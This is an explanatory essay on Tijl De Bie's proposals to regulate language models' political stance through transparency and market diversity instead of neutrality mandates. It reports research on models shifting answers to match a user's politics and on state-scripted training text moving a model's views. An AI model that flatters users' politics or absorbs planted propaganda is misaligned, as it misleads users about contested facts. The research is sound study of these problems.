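# Tijl De Bie's proposals for regulating the ideology of language models: transparency and model diversity

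## The study and its argument against requiring neutrality

Large language models are programs that companies train on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini use them, and many people now look up information this way, including about politics. An answer can be accurate and still favour a side, because any short description of a politician includes some facts and leaves out others. A model's ideological stance is the pattern of favourable and unfavourable judgements in its answers about political figures and ideas. Some governments have begun to write rules about this stance, including neutrality requirements, which forbid a model's answers from favouring any political position.

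Tijl De Bie, professor of artificial intelligence and data science at Ghent University in Belgium, thinks requiring language models to be neutral is a mistake. He bases this view partly on a study he wrote with ten colleagues, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The study compared 19 models from eight countries by asking them about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The team revised the preprint in January 2025, and the journal npj Artificial Intelligence published the study a year later.

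### How the researchers measured a stance

Most earlier researchers gave models political questionnaires. Buyl and colleagues distrust this method because a model's answers change with the wording of the questions and the order of the options, and because few people use a chatbot that way. They instead asked models about historical figures from Pantheon, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They chose figures who were born in 1850 or later, were alive in 1920 or later, and have a Wikipedia summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. More than half are politicians or soldiers. The rest include activists, judges and a few less obvious names, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

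The preprint illustrates the procedure with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents about US government surveillance in 2013. The researchers first typed only "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Claude, a model made by Anthropic, described his career, the leaks, his flight to Russia and the changes in surveillance law that followed, and noted that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor. The researchers then opened a new conversation with Claude, pasted in the account as something that "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude answered "neutral". The researchers used a new conversation because models were much less likely to refuse to give a rating when the text seemed to come from a stranger.

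Since the same model writes each description and rates it, the score reflects both the slant of the description and the model's own standard for what counts as favourable. Two models could write the same paragraph about Snowden and rate it differently. The researchers accept this and count both as part of the model's stance.

The researchers counted each combination of model and language as a separate respondent, so GPT-4o in French and GPT-4o in Russian are two respondents. Not every model supports every language, so this gave 77 respondents and 307,307 answers. Removing refusals, cases of mistaken identity and figures too obscure for most models left 257,417 answers. To identify what each figure stands for, the researchers adapted 61 labels from the Manifesto Project, a scheme that political scientists use to code party programmes, and had GPT-4 assign the labels from each person's English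 Wikipedia summary. For example, one label marks support for the European Union and another marks opposition to it. The researchers then converted each respondent's ratings to numbers from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and averaged them over all the people who share a label, which gave each respondent a profile of 61 averages.

### What the answers showed

The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which data points spread out most, to identify the main lines of disagreement in these profiles. The first axis accounts for 54.7% of the variance and runs from respondents that favour progressive and pluralist figures to those that favour conservative nationalists. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from a position critical of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. The names of the axes are the researchers'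 interpretation of the labels that weigh most on each. About a third of the variance lies outside both axes.

Models shifted along the first axis depending on the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, they gave similar answers and were relatively favourable to figures who stand for human rights, equality, environmentalism or the European Union. In Russian, the same models tended to favour critics of the West, and in Chinese they rated critics of the People's Republic poorly. Discover Magazine, reporting on the preprint's first version, wrote that Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law, both opponents of Beijing, were rated more favourably in English than in Chinese, while Deng Xiaoping was rated more favourably in Chinese.

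The company's home region mattered too. Models from Arab countries differed most from the others, and two of them, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative extreme of the first axis. The contrast was sharpest when region and language were combined. American models questioned in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models questioned in Chinese, which mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

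Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated figures associated with inclusion and sustainability more highly than did Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which gave relatively higher ratings to figures associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen gave higher ratings to advocates of sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to advocates of central planning. The researchers connect this to the companies' markets, since Baidu sells mainly in China and Alibaba competes abroad. The models of OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. This fits the study's title less well, because it is hard to explain if each model simply reflects its owner's politics.

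These results have several limitations. Western figures, especially Americans, are overrepresented, and labels taken from English Wikipedia may reflect a Western view of who counts as corrupt or peaceful. Answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive overall. The researchers could not tell whether this reflects politics or a tendency toward politeness, which survey researchers also see in human respondents, so they rely on relative differences.

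The answers also date from November and December 2024, and newer tests complicate the claim that models reflect their creators. Barmettler (2026) checked this in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. He gave 66 models, gathered between January 2025 and March 2026, the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. All 66 models held similar positions, left of the parliament's centre, and the maker's country did not predict a model's position (p = 0.872).

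This is a serious challenge, but a narrower one than it looks. Barmettler asked the questions only in German, so he could not detect the effect of language, which was large in the Ghent study. He tested models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, but left out Arab and Russian ones. His questionnaire also covered Swiss policy, with items such as a national minimum wage, so it did not test how a Chinese model would assess a Hong Kong dissident like Jimmy Lai. The two results can both be right, since models that agree about Swiss wages may still disagree about Lai.

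*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) places five models, including GPT-5.2, left of centre on economics in English, Spanish and French, though their exact positions vary by language. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes most leading models as left of centre and the evidence on Grok as mixed. Some evaluations also place Grok left of centre, while one found it the only right-leaning model among eight. The 2024 contrast between Gemini and Grok may therefore not hold for their successors.

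### Differences and their causes

Buyl and colleagues measured differences between models but did not study the causes because, they say, most makers publish too little about how they built their models. They give one reason to infer that the makers' choices cause these differences. Models from different regions diverge in ways that the language of the question does not fully explain, so the texts available in each language cannot be the only cause. Design choices, such as which texts a company selects and how it later trains the model with human feedback, plausibly explain the rest.

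A model can also have a political slant that its maker did not intend. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* summarises research in Nature, led by Hannah Waight of the University of Oregon, on how state control of the news media slants models' answers. Governments can influence the text that models learn from, and so affect even models they do not regulate. A company that never considered politics could still release a model with a recognisable stance, and it would be misleading to call that stance "the ideology of their creators".

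### What the preprint recommends

In a short policy passage in its discussion section, the preprint first argues that the choice of a model "is not value-neutral", so people who use models for cultural, political, legal or journalistic work should consider ideological stance alongside cost and accuracy. It adds that where one or a few models dominate a language or region, the political balance of the available texts may shift.

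Attempts to enforce neutrality "should be critically assessed", because neutrality is so poorly defined that requiring it is open to political abuse and can curtail freedom of speech and of information. Regulatory initiatives "may focus on enforcing transparency about design choices" that could affect a model's stance. To preserve the existing diversity of models, regulators "may focus on preventing" de facto monopolies and oligopolies. The findings may also convince governments to encourage home-grown models that better reflect local views, particularly where the dominant languages have few digital resources.

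The passage ends with suggestions for model makers, who may use the study's method to disclose or adjust the stance of their models, and may want to build models that consumers can tune themselves. The warning against neutrality requirements is firm, but the alternatives are suggestions, nearly all worded with "may", that the study did not test.

### The argument against a neutrality requirement

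The argument draws on the work of Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist. In her theory of agonistic pluralism, Mouffe argues that democracy depends on open competition between political positions and that suppressing this competition in the name of neutrality damages it. On this view, having models with different stances is a healthy sign. Buyl and colleagues also cite Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci to support the claim that ideological neutrality is ill-posed.

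The practical argument does not depend on Mouffe. De Bie told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that people will give different answers when asked what "neutral" means on an issue, particularly if they come from different cultures. But a legal rule needs one answer, and whoever enforces the rule has to supply it. That gives a government, or the officials it appoints, a say over what millions of people read and a strong temptation to call its own position the neutral one. This harms both readers and companies. In *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, an essay for a public event in Ghent, De Bie (2026) stresses that European law protects the right to hear diverse voices as well as the right to speak.

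De Bie gives the example of Elon Musk, who shared the study on his platform X with the caption "Imagine an all-powerful woke AI." De Bie infers that Musk considers Grok the most neutral model, though the caption does not mention Grok, and adds that others may well disagree. The anecdote still illustrates his point about disagreement, because the researchers had declined to call any model biased, and the owner of one model read their results as evidence of bias in the others.

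Barmettler's second experiment suggests that a regulator's verdict would depend partly on the choice of test, a difficulty De Bie does not raise. He gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and asked them to vote. One refused almost every time. The other eight, which had agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, now mostly sided with the centre and centre-right. Grok voted yes on only three proposals, and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. A regulator would therefore find a left-wing slant if it used the questionnaire, but caution if it used the ballots.

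### The American and Chinese rules

President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Trump lists the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among the faults of DEI, but gives no example of a dogma from the other side. The order is very close to what De Bie predicts, an official text that demands neutrality and takes a position in defining it.

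Other parts of the order fit his warning less well. The order covers only government purchases, and Trump says in it that he is reluctant to regulate models on the private market. Developers may build in a political judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it, and they can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. A citizen who dislikes the government's choice can use another model. The order could therefore affect access to information only indirectly, if companies changed the model they sell to everyone to keep a customer as large as the government.

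In December 2025, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to give staff a way to report violations (Vought, 2025). His memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It lapses after two years unless his office decides otherwise. Hickok (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves.

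The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then drafted its own contract clause. Large technology companies objected, in part to the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The October 2026 version mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memorandum of 20 October 2026 that calls compliance with the order and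 the budget office's guidance mandatory and supplies model contract language.

The American case thus supports De Bie's argument about the standard, because "unsolicited ideological content" has no obvious boundary and the officials who run the tests will have to decide what counts. It does not prove the abuse he fears, since neither Will nor Harper reports that an agency has rejected a model for its politics.

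In De Bie's summary, China's rule is that AI may not contradict socialist values. Because the rule openly protects one ideology instead of requiring neutrality, it tells us little about neutrality requirements, but it does show how far a state can go once it sets the standard. Chinese models rated dissidents as one would expect under such a rule, although the study cannot show that the rule caused those ratings. The gap between Qwen and Wenxiaoyan suggests that the rule leaves companies some freedom.

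### Can a model be more or less neutral?

Much of De Bie's argument treats neutrality as something a model either has or lacks. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, agree with him that no model can be fully neutral and give more of the reasons: moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position, saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side, and training data and human feedback carry the leanings of the people who produce them. But they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and conclude that developers should try to approximate it.

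They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related facts without answering the question, set out all reasonable views, or label its own slant. Across many answers, a system can treat all users and comparable topics alike (speaking of Trump in the same tone as of Obama, for instance), mirror each user's views, or come with an account of its biases. The eighth way is to offer a range of models with different stances. Every option has drawbacks. For example, refusal frustrates users and may withhold information about their rights, and setting out all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

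Fisher and colleagues also tried to measure the result. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21%. GPT-4o itself graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with its grades 75% of the time, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. The gap is still too large to dismiss easily, so it is meaningful to call one model more even-handed than another.

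Companies have started to run such tests on their own models. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in 2025, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites as earlier work. Vought's guidance invites agencies to ask vendors for evaluations that use paired political prompts. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Promptfoo, an outside testing company, gave leading models 2,500 political statements in 2025. All the models came out left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 nearest to neutral. "Neutral" here means the midpoint of a scale that Promptfoo chose, and Fisher and colleagues would call that midpoint a position too.

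De Bie has partly accepted this reply. He told Dolan that a model can present several viewpoints for balance, but that it "will always have to make subjective choices as to what to emphasize." The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. A narrow duty to treat mirrored questions alike would give officials far less discretion than a general duty to be neutral, so the warning about political abuse is a much weaker objection to the narrow duty. Some discretion would remain, because someone must decide which questions mirror each other.

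The study cannot settle whether neutrality is possible, because disagreement among 19 models does not prove that no neutral position exists. Buyl and colleagues deliberately left "neutral" undefined, so they could not measure how close any model came to it, and they overstate their results by calling them "empirical evidence" for the philosophers' view. The results do show that, if neutrality is a single point, companies whose models diverge on the same figures cannot all have reached it, whatever they promise in their marketing. The stronger claim, that no such point exists, rests on the philosophical arguments and would do so even if all 19 models had agreed.

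## Transparency about a model's design choices

Buyl and colleagues suggest that, instead of requiring language models to be neutral, regulators enforce transparency about "design choices that may impact their ideological stances". The journal version keeps this wording. Neither version specifies what a company would have to disclose, whether the public, a regulator or independent researchers should receive it, or what the penalty for refusing would be. The introduction's examples of design choices are a model's architecture, the selection of its training data, and later interventions such as human feedback, system prompts and guardrails. The disclosures suggested below are one interpretation of those examples, not De Bie's own list.

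A transparency rule would give officials less power over content than a neutrality requirement would. An official can check whether a company has published its data sources without deciding which sources are politically balanced. But the proposal's wording is broad. Almost any choice "may impact" a model's stance, so someone would still have to decide which choices the rule covers.

### Where a stance can enter

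A model first learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the web, which the company selects and filters. The company could disclose its sources, the share of text in each language and the rules it uses to remove pages. Readers could then check explanations that are now guesses. For example, Buyl and colleagues suggest that Russia's YandexGPT may reflect Russian texts more strongly than Claude does, because YandexGPT supports only Russian and English. Breakdowns by language would show whether Russian text makes up a larger share of YandexGPT's training data than of Claude's.

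The company then trains the model further on example conversations and on human judgements of which answers are better. For this stage, it could publish its instructions to the judges, some information about who they are, and samples of the conversations. This stage matters because a small amount of text can have a large effect. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, most of which came out left of centre. He then showed that further training on "modest amounts of politically aligned data" could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. A company that described only its main collection of text could therefore leave out the part that matters most. Rozado also tested five models without this later training, which did not show the same lean, but their answers were too incoherent for him to conclude that the training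 causes it.

Companies also steer finished models with guardrails, which block certain answers, and with system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives along with each user's question. A system prompt is the easiest design choice to disclose because it is a short text in ordinary language. Readers could quickly see whether the company told the model to avoid a topic or to treat some sources as unreliable.

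Publishing a system prompt does not show whether the model follows it. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about how well they work. Some researchers report that system prompts make models safer or less biased. Others find that models stop following instructions in long conversations, or respond differently when the order of the rules changes. A business that builds a product on another company's model also usually adds its own instructions, so publishing one set would not reveal the others, and companies can quickly rewrite any of them. Neumann and colleagues warn that rules based on reading these texts can give policymakers a "false sense of control". The American procurement rules carry this risk, because they accept a system prompt as evidence of neutrality without clearly requiring anyone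 to test its effect.

Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, partly for security, since a published prompt can help people get around it. A regulator could address this by letting independent researchers see the full text and publishing a shorter version, but De Bie and his coauthors do not discuss the problem.

### Influence that the maker may not have chosen

The term "design choices" suggests that someone at the company made a decision, but state-controlled media can slant a model without such a decision. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies tracing this influence.

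They began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text. They compared its roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents with newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and articles from a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long sequences of words with this state-coordinated material. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

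The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, a Meta model whose inner workings are open to researchers, on different sets of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

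The researchers could not repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they looked for signs of the same influence. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. A comparison of 37 countries found that where the press was less free, commercial models favoured the government more in the country's own language than in English. This result is only a correlation, and the companies' training data remain secret. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but coauthor Solomon Messing has since repeated the main ones on current models and reports that the core findings hold.

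These findings support disclosure of training data, because the researchers could trace the scripted articles directly only in an open collection. They also show that someone has to search the text itself, because even an honest list of sources would not reveal most of the scripted articles. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, and the rest had spread elsewhere on the web. Even if a company excluded every Chinese government site, most of the scripted text would remain.

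Some design choices may not look political to the people who make them. Waight and colleagues point out that state media are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or sue AI companies that use their articles. A company may decide not to pay for newspapers simply to save money, but this could shift the political balance of what its model learns. A useful transparency rule would therefore have to cover what a company finds when it examines its data, as well as its deliberate choices.

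### Disclosing choices and measuring answers

Disclosure describes how a company built a model. Outsiders can also measure how the model answers, as the Ghent study did, without the company's help, and the results are closer to what most users want to know. But measurement does not explain why a model takes a particular stance, and it can miss things that the company could disclose. For instance, the Ghent team sent all its questions from Belgium, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may filter answers differently in other countries.

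The team could not study causes because too little information had been published. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it also means the study could not show which disclosures would let anyone predict a model's stance, which is the main gap in the proposal. Experiments by Rozado and by Waight and colleagues show that certain kinds of text can shift a model's stance, but that is different from predicting where a commercial model will end up after hundreds of decisions.

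Teuken, a German model in the study, allows a rough comparison between a stated design aim and a measured stance. Its makers said openly that they wanted it to reflect European values better than models built mainly around English. In French and Spanish, it was a clear outlier at the progressive end of the map. The aim and the result seem to fit, but this is a single case, and "European values" could describe many positions. A proper test would need many models with both a published design and a measured stance, and enforced transparency would help provide the design information.

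Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires and then asked them to label bias in news articles. A model's position on the questionnaires did not predict how it labelled the news. Readers may therefore learn little from a published score about how a model behaves on other tasks.

### What companies already publish

Some companies already disclose part of this voluntarily. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec* (2025), a long description of how it wants its models to behave. In it, the company commits to being open about the important rules behind that behaviour and the reasons for them. It also says its models must not be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists political rules from an earlier version, including one that tells models to take an objective point of view.

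A reader learns from this what OpenAI is aiming for, but not what it counts as objective. De Bie sees the same difficulty in the word "neutral". A description of intended behaviour also doesn't show which texts a model learned from or who judged its answers. Written rules cannot cover every case, and the more a company leaves to a model's judgement, the less its published rules help an outsider predict what the model will write about a disputed question.

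Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a similar document, which states the values and priorities the company wants its model to have. xAI instead publishes system prompts for Grok. These are more concrete because they are instructions the model receives, but they don't describe the training that determines how Grok responds to them.

Published prompts are most useful when the prompts change. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. News reports identified the topic as South Africa's racial politics. A dated public record of every change would let outsiders spot such an edit themselves, but only if the company published every version promptly, including changes it had not authorised. A voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that.

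### Answers that change with the user

Even a complete description of a model might not tell users what answers they will get, because the model may answer different users differently. Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) at the University of Campinas (UNICAMP) in Brazil tested this in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*. They had three models write pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics and kept only the pairs that three other models unanimously sorted into left and right. From these they chose 56 pairs on seven topics, such as welfare, security and the economy.

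The researchers then asked 21 models to rate each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) under three conditions. They gave the models either no information about the user, a system prompt saying the user identifies with the left, or one saying the user identifies with the right. Most models rated each statement seven times in each condition, which gave 47,376 answers. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rating of the left-wing statement from the rating of the right-wing one. A model's score is the average of these differences, which can range from -4 (fully left) to +4 (fully right).

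When the models knew nothing about the user, all but one of the 21, Grok 4.1, were left of the midpoint. When told the user's politics, all 21 moved towards the user's side. Most models that started on the left ended up on the right when the user was right-wing. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models, so the user's politics could matter more than the choice of model. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. According to *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano changed the most and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the least.

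The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use. Models treat system prompts as instructions, so a model may interpret a sentence about the user's politics as a request to take that side. The models also had to choose one of five ratings, whereas in a normal conversation they might set out both views. Models wrote the statements, so the left-wing and right-wing versions may not be equally persuasive. Soares and colleagues therefore put little weight on where the models started. However, they tested the models without memory of earlier conversations, and a chatbot that remembers months of a user's questions could infer that person's politics without being told.

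This is a serious problem for any scheme that gives each model a single published stance. A label that described a model as left of centre would mislead right-wing users if the same model gave them right-wing answers. The Ghent study has the same weakness, because its prompts included no information about the user. A better label would give the model's position when it has no information about the user and how far that position shifts when it has some. Soares and colleagues recommend that auditors measure this shift and check whether models' answers still include facts and arguments the user may not like.

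Disclosure could help explain the shift. Soares and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's size and how far it shifts (p = 0.434). They suspect, but did not test, that the shift comes from human feedback, since people may prefer answers that agree with them. If companies published what they ask their human judges to reward, researchers could compare those instructions with how far each model shifts.

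### A public dashboard and adjustable models

Buyl and colleagues propose a public dashboard where ordinary users could explore the ideological positions of different models. They present this as future work, and have made their data and code freely available. The website that Messing built for the Nature study already lets visitors compare how current models write about governments in different languages, although it covers the influence of state media and not ideology in general.

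A full dashboard would need constant updating, because companies replace their models several times a year. Testing one model in all six languages with the Ghent method takes about 48,000 questions, which is manageable because a program can ask them automatically. The greater danger is that companies would train their models to do well on a test whose questions are public. Buyl and colleagues suggest that makers could use the method to adjust a model's stance. The organisers could keep some questions secret, but this would make the dashboard itself somewhat less transparent.

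The researchers also suggest that companies develop models that consumers can set to an ideological position of their choice. Rozado's experiment suggests that this is technically possible, and the UNICAMP results show that one sentence about the user can already shift a model's position a long way. With an open setting, users would know what the model is doing, which they don't when it quietly matches its answers to their views.

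It is less clear that adjustable models would serve the open competition between political positions that Mouffe values. If everyone sets a model to their own views and leaves it there, each user sees only one position, even if models across society express many. A setting that let users switch easily, or compare answers to the same question from two positions side by side, would fit her theory better.

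## Keeping a diverse market of models

Disclosure is little use to someone who has only one model to choose from. Buyl and colleagues therefore also suggest that regulators prevent monopolies and oligopolies, so that models with different stances stay available. In his essay, De Bie asks whether it would be better to regulate the market more strictly and the models less strictly, by strengthening the laws that break up powerful monopolies and giving AI developers as much freedom as existing law allows. He does not say what market share would be too large, or whether a regulator should break up a company that grew simply because people preferred its product.

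### The comparison with the press

De Bie explained the idea to Dolan by comparing models with newspapers. Journalism "is not and cannot be value-neutral", he said, and liberal democracies have responded by protecting press freedom. He suggested similar rules to guarantee a "freedom of AI" while preventing monopolies and oligopolies.

The comparison with press freedom works well on the main point. A conservative newspaper and a socialist one can both report accurately and still choose different stories, and someone who reads both learns what each leaves out. No official has to decide which is neutral. Press freedom also leaves ordinary laws in place, such as libel law, and De Bie would likewise keep the existing legal limits on speech.

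The comparison with newspapers works less well on the cost of entry. Building a leading model from scratch takes far more money than starting a newspaper, so few companies can do it. But a newcomer with a different political outlook can adapt an existing model, because some companies publish models that anyone may modify. Rozado's experiment showed that a modest amount of further training can move a model to a chosen political position. Reaching users is harder for the newcomer than producing such a model.

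People also use assistants differently from newspapers. Someone who relies on one assistant for emails, homework and holiday plans will probably ask it about politics too, without having chosen it for its politics. A model's stance is also harder to see than a newspaper's. Every buyer of a newspaper gets the same front page, which critics can point to, while a model answers each user privately and its answers can change with the language and the user. The Ghent researchers had to ask about thousands of people to map the models' stances, and no ordinary user will do that.

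### From competition rules to varied reading

Competition rules can widen what people read only if they keep several suppliers in the market and those suppliers offer models with different stances. Users must also know about the differences and consider them when choosing a model. Their choices must then expose them to a range of views, which is the open competition between positions that Mouffe has in mind.

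An example with invented numbers shows how this can fail even when the competition rules succeed. Suppose five companies have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of all chatbot use in a country. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. In this example, the index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 4,150. If a regulator splits the largest company into three with 20% each, the index falls to 1,750. But all three new companies start with the same model, and if they keep its stance, models with that stance still account for 60% of use. If the other four companies each have a different stance, an index calculated from the shares of stances instead of companies would still be 4,150.

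A regulator who wanted diverse stances would have to measure stances as well as market shares. This is a difficulty for De Bie, because someone would have to decide when two stances differ enough to count separately. That decision would give officials less power than defining neutrality would, but it would still be a political judgement about what models write.

### How concentrated the market is

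Estimates of the real market differ widely. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that users were increasingly choosing Gemini. According to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), the analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, with every other company below 5%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of a little over 3,000. The shares appear to be based on the number of users (1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million), so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini probably counts twice.

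Counting visits gives a very different result. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. An 81% share alone produces an index above 6,500.

Both estimates can be right if people open ChatGPT much more often than its rivals. Sessions are probably the better guide to political influence, since someone who opens Gemini once a month reads little of what it writes. However, a count of chatbot visits may miss answers that Google's models give inside its other products. Neither figure shows usage in a particular country, where a model with a small worldwide share could still be the main source of answers. Buyl and colleagues worry about models that dominate one language, region or social group.

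### Whether rival models give similar answers

A market with many suppliers offers little choice if their models all write much the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' answers are, using 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and compared them by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest the similarity may arise because companies use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but they could not check this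 because the training details are secret.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original paper used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these naturally have little in common. The new study instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, the level the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

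Some convergence remained, since answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people would have been more original. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is also more cautious and presents the comparison with unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.

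Neither team measured political stance, and their method would detect it poorly. Two accounts of Jimmy Lai could share most of their facts and vocabulary while one presents him as a champion of democracy and the other as a criminal. The software would probably rate them as similar, despite the difference in political stance that matters to De Bie.

Direct tests of political stance give mixed results. Barmettler and the Brazilian team found almost every model on the left, whereas the Ghent study found more variety but still grouped OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together. If that grouping still held, ChatGPT and Claude, which together have 56.7% of users in Sensor Tower's count, would share one broad stance. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that counting companies can overstate how many stances are available.

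Competition could even make models more alike. Companies that want the same large customers have a reason to avoid answers that offend any of them. A small company that trains its model on the output of a larger rival's model may copy that model's ideological stance along with its skills.

### What European regulators have done

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has focused on whether rival assistants can reach users. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp, which it owns. From 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. In March Meta let the others return for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban in practice. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the antitrust investigation continues (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures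 on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

The Commission had last used this emergency power in 2019. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that without interim measures the market "could have tipped" towards one company before the investigation ended. The order lasts until June 2029 at the latest. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

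Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta would appeal, and that it complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free. The order gives WhatsApp users more choice and helps small assistants such as Luzia and Poke. Meta's objection matters for diversity because the order also helps ChatGPT, which already leads the market and may grow further.

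In July the Commission issued two binding decisions on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, treat their competitors. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes both decisions. From July 2027, Android users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and let it act inside apps, for instance to book a taxi. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web.

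*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the April draft of the Android decision well targeted, because an assistant needs this access to work properly on a phone. The final version is looser, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that five of the twelve features the decision covers now depend on a certification scheme that Google runs.

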